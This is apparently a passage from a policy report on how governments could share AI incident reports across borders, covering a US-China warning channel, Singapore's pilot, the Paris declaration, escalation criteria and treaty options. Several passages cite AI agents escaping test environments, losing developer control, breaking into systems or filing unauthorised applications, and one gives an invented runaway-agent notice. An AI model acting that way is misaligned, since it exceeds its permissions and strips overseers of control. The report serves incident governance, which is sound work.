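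By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open, or that a separate November session had taken place. They may count the Shenzhen meeting as that session. Ten weeks is a short time for rivals to set up a secure link, so the delay is only weak evidence that either has lost interest. For now, an American official who learns of a runaway agent in a Chinese network has to use existing channels. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

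Those channels are slow. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, note that the military telephone link between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The officials who answer may also know little about AI. But if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026).

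### What the channel could look like

Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel between American and Chinese civilian agencies. The State Department could run the American side with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials would send technical facts about malfunctions, thefts, misuse by criminals and losses of control. They would not use the channel to argue over blame, exchange intelligence or discuss clearly hostile acts by either state. Regular messages between emergencies would keep it working.

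In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a larger structure than Elmgren and Koh's channel. Standing groups, some including military officials, would agree definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. This would help with the missing definitions, but a larger structure takes longer to build and involves more meetings that either side could cancel in a dispute. The two governments could start with Elmgren and Koh's channel and use the wider dialogue to improve its rules.

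The threshold for a warning needs more thought than it gets in either proposal. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't qualify, but the Chinese government would want to hear about a similar break-in at a Chinese bank. A better rule might require a notice whenever an uncontrolled agent may have entered an important system in the other country, whatever damage it has done. The sender often can't see the damage, so it shouldn't have to prove any before giving notice.

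#### A warning that gives little away

*Incident reporting*, another proposal for the two countries, suggests that a short notice within 48 hours should include the nature of the failure, whether the sender has contained it, the impact and the planned follow-up. That is a reasonable deadline for a first report but useless in a crisis that lasts minutes. The first message could be much shorter. Here is an invented example:

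> **Notice 1, 3 March, 14:20 UTC.** An AI agent run by a company in our country has left its test environment. It may have entered computers at a water utility in your eastern region. Our government did not order this. The company shut the agent down at 13:50, but we can't yet rule out other copies. Please check for connections since 09:00 from the two internet addresses below. Our duty officer will send an update every hour.

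The recipient learns where to look, what to look for and whether the danger may be continuing. The sentence about the government is meant to prevent retaliation. The utility can compare the two addresses with its own records, which makes the message more useful and more credible.

The notice omits the company, the model, its test scores and the method the agent used to get in. *Incident reporting* would also include a model card, which is a developer's description of a model and its abilities. A public model's card reveals nothing new, but an unreleased model's card could alert a rival to the model's existence and abilities, so a first warning should leave the card out.

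Whether to omit the method is harder to decide. The utility may be able to find the weakness by checking its own logs, and a working description could let the recipient's hackers exploit the weakness elsewhere, including against the sender. But if the utility can't find it, other attackers may exploit it too. The sender could use the second message to name the type of equipment affected, and give the technical details once the manufacturer has a fix.

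Even this short notice reveals that a company has an agent capable of entering a water utility. The sender can't hide that for long from a victim that keeps logs, so it loses little by disclosing it early. The notice also avoids most of the legal barriers described earlier, because it contains no conversations or controlled know-how, and officials need not treat it as classified if they learned of the incident from the company.

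### Why sceptics expect silence or misuse

Past crises give reason to doubt that anyone would answer a hotline call. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also didn't use the military telephone link during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren take as their model have been unreliable too, since China cancelled them in 2022 and didn't resume them until 2024.

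The record is discouraging, but an AI warning would differ from these calls. In each crisis, answering the telephone might have looked weak and offered little in return. The government receiving the notice above gets information that could protect its water supply, and can read it without replying. The United States and Russia already exchange written notices this way. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange short messages in fixed formats around the clock. The first agreement to set up the centers dates from 1987, during the Cold War.

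Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, makes the more serious objection that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres would be pointless without regulation that makes companies accountable. A government knows when it moves its own missiles, but it knows what an AI company's agents are doing only if the company notices and tells it. The United States mostly relies on companies to volunteer this information. The Hugging Face break-in and the false tip to the Philadelphia police support her argument. In each case the developer was slow to notice what its own model had done, so no hotline could have carried a prompt warning.

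A government could also misuse the channel by disguising a deliberate attack as an accident, or by using the other side's notices as clues about its best models. Elmgren and Koh add that American officials may fear that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk. There are some signs of this. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Washington has tightened its oversight of frontier models.

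The risk of false claims and the problem of uninformed governments make each other worse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose officials find a foreign AI agent in their power grid and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe the other government would send a notice after 80% of accidents and falsely claim an accident after 20% of attacks.

| Share of accidents that lead to a notice | Chance of an attack if a notice comes | Chance of an attack if none comes |
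|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 40% | 53% |

When companies report incidents well, a notice is reassuring even though some notices are lies. When they report poorly, the channel barely changes what officials should think. The most dangerous case is a recipient that assumes reporting is good when it is poor, because it would take silence from a government that didn't know about the accident as strong evidence of an attack.

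Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right that the governments should start now, since a channel requires few resources. Each government should use its first routine messages to explain what its companies have to report and how quickly, so that the other knows how much to infer from an absence of reports.

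## Proposed legal mechanisms for routine sharing

Most findings cross borders only because someone decides, case by case, to send them. Governments and researchers have proposed ways to make sharing routine, ranging from a voluntary standard form to a treaty duty to warn other countries. Governments have mostly backed proposals that leave the law unchanged, and most proposals to change it do not yet have any government's support.

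### A common form

The OECD's reporting framework of February 2025 has no legal force. Its questions fall under eight headings, including the harm, the economic sector, the model and its data. Regulators can add these questions to their own forms, which would let an official in Seoul sort Brazilian reports by type of harm without reading every file.

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, stressed the importance of coordinated incident reporting at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to fit the framework.

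Few people object to a reporting form, because it is easy to adopt. But a form doesn't determine who must report, how soon, or who may read the report.

### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries exchange AI incident reports, speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission hosted by Norway and Finland. He argued that information about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from developers, but that the businesses and governments using the models see failures too. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports him as saying that some of these failures fall under no existing duty to report, but that others could still learn from them.

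EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what a report should contain. They would then test secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and only afterwards consider a wider scheme. Any exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities.

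Suppose an AI agent at a hospital in Singapore deletes a week of appointments, and staff restore them from a backup before any patient notices. The hospital may have no duty to report this, and the developer in California may never hear of it. Under the pilot, the hospital could report it to a Singaporean agency, which would send a short version of the report to the other participants. A hospital in Oslo could then switch off the feature that caused the deletion.

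Finland and Norway announced expert talks after the meeting, but they set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Developers may not resist the pilot, since the Frontier Model Forum wants near misses left to voluntary channels. GovAI wants companies to be required to report near misses, so it would probably find the pilot too weak. The allowance for commercial sensitivity is also a concern, because a reluctant company can describe almost anything as sensitive.

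#### What aviation offers

Wong took the idea from aviation, where a voluntary scheme of this kind has run since 1976. American pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

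Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, governs the investigation of aircraft accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates. The countries where it was designed, built and registered, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame.

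The system worked well after a Boeing 777 lost power and landed short of the runway at Heathrow in January 2008. British investigators worked with American officials, Boeing and the engine maker, Rolls-Royce. They concluded that ice in the fuel had probably blocked a heat exchanger, and a similar loss of power over Montana that November supported that conclusion. Rolls-Royce redesigned the part, and airlines around the world replaced it.

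Information sharing worked badly after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. That December, the US regulator estimated that the aircraft's flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing a year later, after a second MAX had crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

An AI scheme could easily copy NASA's role by sending reports to a safety institute that can't fine anyone. The incentive to report is harder to copy, because a pilot who reports a mistake gains protection from a penalty, while the hospital in Singapore faces no penalty and so gains nothing by reporting. Air-crash investigators can also rely on flight recorders, which the law requires on airliners, while many AI agents have no comparable record.

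### The leaders' call and what followed

The October meeting was itself a follow-up to a statement of 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, made three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
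- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" is weaker than it seems, because the request is addressed to companies and the signatories did not commit to passing a law that requires testing. They also did not specify what form the shared reports should take, when they are due or who should receive them. The institution would meet to discuss what models can do, so it might never consider an accident involving a less capable model.

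Two more countries had joined by late October. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as non-signatories. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China.

Singapore has pushed hardest for a global body to oversee AI. Its foreign minister raised the idea at the UN in September, according to *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (CNA, 2026). *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that in October Wong called for an independent body that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time. The next day, governments at a closed meeting in Singapore asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-driven cyberattacks faster, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026).

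#### The Paris declaration

The most detailed result so far is a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France brokered on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list includes only five of the 20 countries in the original September call and omits Singapore.

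The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. They recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones between governments, between companies or between the two. They also saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

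Only the first of these is a promise to act, and the word "non-sensitive" excludes most of the findings that the law restricts. The text was still changing as more governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an earlier version, with six governments, that did not yet list verification as an urgent priority.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

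Britain has said it wants to broker a global agreement while it chairs the G20, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that it plans to take international AI standards there in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a rule on sharing. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs a smaller forum, Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

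### Deciding which incidents need an international response

Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration defines a serious incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that an official would apply in sequence to reach one of three decisions: *escalate* (countries need to coordinate), *alert* (other countries should know) or *discard* (no international response).

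| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
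| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, judge them together |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised type, and at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Escalate if the harm is also severe; otherwise it may justify an alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate reason to escalate |
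| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Alert |

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented cases. They classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The method worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool against several countries. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. They discarded the case of an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

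#### What the existing laws miss

The exercise also exposed four weaknesses in current rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

Some rules require a report only after harm that the reporting company can't see. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if someone is hurt. The developer would notice the theft but probably couldn't see what the thief did next.

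Rules also tend to treat each incident separately. In one of the ten cases, users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

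Other thresholds are hard to apply quickly. One of the AI Act's tests is whether an event infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a developer's engineers can't readily judge. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are clear but miss many incidents. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's intermediate approach, which uses measures such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states.

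The last weakness concerns harm that never starts or stops on a particular day. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that reacted to any such harm would always be in effect. Banks deal with fraud by setting a tolerance and acting when losses exceed it. If a regulator set the tolerance at 0.08%, it would step in once about 70,000 more people a week were affected. But OpenAI's figure was a single snapshot, and Anthropic measures something different, so regulators don't yet have a baseline.

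#### How far to trust the framework

The framework's result for the Grok images depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of their numerical scale. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for combining these scores. The team still classed both cases as severe enough to escalate, though another assessor might have chosen an alert. As is normal for a first attempt, the same team designed the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results, so independent officials should repeat the exercise.

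The work dates from April 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. California's law did not require a report of the break-in, but Criterion 3 would probably have required immediate escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. However, the Anthropic model that filed 20 visa applications had also gone beyond its limits. If that counts as losing control, Criterion 3 would require an international response to an incident in which nobody was hurt, so the criterion needs a minimum level of seriousness.

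Better criteria won't help if nobody has the data to apply them. Developers can see most dangerous behaviour before anyone else but have the least reason to report it, and Gomez and colleagues regard this as an argument for compulsory reporting. Developers also miss some patterns. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

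### Changes to the law

Five legal changes would address the barriers more directly. Swire wants an exception for security data in data-transfer rules, Arnold and Llerena want the US government to use the gateway in the EU's AI Act, and GovAI has recommended trials of safe harbours. Recognition of safe harbours by other countries, a general export licence for safety findings, and a treaty duty to notify seem to be only theoretical for now, since no government appears to have published a draft of any of them.

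#### Gateways between regulators

A legal gateway would let an authority send a foreign counterpart a report that confidentiality rules would otherwise stop it from sharing. The AI Act and New York's law each contain a partial gateway, but nothing connects the two. Securities regulators solved a similar problem in 2002 with a multilateral memorandum drawn up by their international organisation, IOSCO.

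A regulator that wants to join the memorandum must first show that its national law allows it to obtain bank and trading records and give them to foreign regulators. Many countries changed their secrecy laws to qualify. The recipient must keep the records confidential and use them only for permitted purposes. Members made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by 2015, which is good evidence that regulators find it useful.

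The information-sharing agreement among securities regulators failed when one member's secrecy laws limited what it could share. China's regulator joined in 2007, but its American counterpart repeatedly asked for audit files on Chinese companies suspected of fraud and did not get them, partly because China treats some of these files as state secrets. American audit inspectors obtained full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

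The entry test would be worth copying, because authorities would learn before an emergency whether they may send a report abroad. California's emergency office would probably fail it today. The memorandum works mainly by request, but officials can't request reports on near misses they haven't heard of, so an AI version would have to require members to offer reports unprompted. It would also have to admit safety institutes, many of which are not regulators.

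Securities regulators also have an arrangement for sharing personal data, which the European Data Protection Board approved in 2019. It lets European regulators send the data to regulators abroad without standard contractual clauses. A similar arrangement might suit CAISI, which can't join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It would cover data from European public bodies but not from companies.

#### A general export licence for safety findings

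Exporters don't apply for a general licence individually. Anyone who meets its conditions may use it. The EU already has one that covers most listed items going to the United States, Britain, Japan and a few other partners. A licence for safety findings could fill the gap left by the Wassenaar exclusions, which protect people who report software flaws but not people who report dangerous answers about biology. Its main terms might read:

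> A person may send controlled technical information about a flaw in an AI model to the model's developer, or to a safety institute listed in the schedule, to have the flaw fixed or its severity assessed. The sender must use an encrypted channel and keep a record for five years. The recipient may not pass on the controlled information. This licence does not cover working weapons, hacking tools or embargoed countries.

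Any government could issue such a licence without waiting for the others. Getting all the Wassenaar members to agree would be much harder, because they decide by consensus and Russia is one of them.

Officials could reasonably object that a biological method is dangerous in itself. Installing a patch makes a software flaw useless to attackers, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen recipe. Officials might therefore limit the licence to developers in allied countries, which would exclude Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies whose open-weight models are used worldwide. Senders could still give those companies the prompt and a description of the danger, which usually need no licence.

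#### An exception in data-transfer rules

The GDPR's public-interest exception depends on other EU or national laws, so legislators could make it much easier to use without amending the GDPR. They could add a sentence to another law recognising the exchange of AI safety findings as a public interest. The GDPR's preamble gives exchanges between financial supervisors and the tracing of infectious diseases as examples of such interests. European regulators say the exception should not become the normal basis for large, systematic transfers, so the change would mainly help with warnings.

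Swire's proposal is broader, since he would protect security data generally. Privacy campaigners such as noyb would probably object that governments also use "security" to justify surveillance. A narrow exception could meet much of that concern. It would cover account names, internet addresses and records of what an agent did, but not people's conversations, and it would forbid the recipient to use the data for anything else.

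An EU exception would not affect Chinese or Indian localisation rules. Trade agreements are a more likely remedy for those. The trans-Pacific agreement known as the CPTPP, for example, limits its members' power to require local data storage, although it allows exceptions for public policy. Neither China nor India is a member, though China has applied to join.

#### A safe harbour that other countries recognise

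More countries are creating safe harbours for security researchers. Portugal did so in December 2025, after Belgium. Other countries do not yet honour these protections, but would under a mutual-recognition agreement. If Belgium and Canada had one, a researcher in Brussels who met Belgium's conditions could show Canadian prosecutors a Belgian certificate, and they would not charge her for the same test.

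Existing treaties provide a starting point. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime exempts authorised testing from its ban on hacking tools. The newer UN convention encourages states to recognise legitimate security research, but only as far as their own law permits. The Paris signatories also committed to giving whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation, but did not say whether the protection would cover an employee in one country who warns a government in another.

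Prosecutors might object that criminals would pose as researchers. Conditions such as prompt reporting and a ban on keeping other people's data would reduce that risk. Private lawsuits are a harder problem because an agreement between prosecutors would not stop a company from suing the researcher. Legislators would have to limit those lawsuits as well.

#### A treaty duty to notify

A treaty could oblige governments to warn each other, a duty that already exists in nuclear safety and public health. The US-China channel creates no such duty because it is based on announcements.

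The duty to report nuclear accidents followed the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which Soviet officials did not announce until more than two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force by October. It requires a government to notify affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, but it may mark information as confidential. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

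Japanese officials informed the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the agency sent updates to other governments. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and thought a Russian reprocessing plant was the likely source. Russia denied that an accident had occurred, and no country has given notice of one.

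The International Health Regulations contain a more flexible test. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate triggers on this list. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

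If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO may also ask about unofficial reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

South Africa told the WHO about the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and laboratories elsewhere began looking for it. Dozens of countries then restricted travel from southern Africa, so reporting the variant hurt the region. The rules had worked less well in December 2019, when the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources and had to ask China to confirm them. China replied after about two days, past the deadline.

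An AI treaty could copy both the short list of events that always require notice and the right to ask other governments about unofficial reports. The right to ask might be more valuable, since journalists have already found incidents before governments did. With that right, when Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacked German website, the German government could have asked the US government to respond within a day.

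Enforcement would be harder than in either field. Neighbours can measure fallout and doctors can test patients, but an AI agent that hides its actions may leave no evidence that another country can trace. A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it, as Al-Sayed's criticism of hotlines implies, so domestic reporting duties would have to come first. Political support is also weak, because the United States left the WHO in January 2026 and neither it nor China signed the September call. The nuclear convention shows that governments can agree on a treaty within months, though that agreement followed a disaster.

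### The mechanisms against the four barriers

The entries in the table hold only if each mechanism works as its supporters intend. None can force a government to release a classified finding, because even treaties let states withhold secrets. The best available remedy is an unclassified summary below a tear line, which a treaty or gateway could require for every serious AI finding.

| Mechanism | Privacy law | Localisation | Export controls | Classification |
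|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD form | No change, but a form without names avoids most of it | No change; short answers are rarely restricted | No change; leave out controlled details | No change |
| Singapore's pilot | No change; anonymous summaries can travel | No change; an agency can keep the original at home | No change; leave out controlled details | Secret findings stay out |
| Paris declaration | No change | No change | Non-sensitive findings only | Non-sensitive findings only |
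| Gateway between regulators | Solved for public bodies if data-protection authorities approve | Helps where the law lets officials send what companies can't | Controlled details may still need a licence | Members may refuse |
| General export licence | No change | No change | Solved for listed recipients | No change |
| Data-transfer exception | Solved for urgent or limited sharing | Solved only where the country storing the data adopts it | No change | No change |
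| Recognised safe harbour | May prevent punishment but doesn't authorise a transfer | Same | Same, if the agreement covers export offences | Unlikely to cover secrets |
| Treaty duty to notify | Supports the public-interest exception | Solved only if members change their own law | Members could license notices in advance | States may withhold secrets; a tear-line rule would help |
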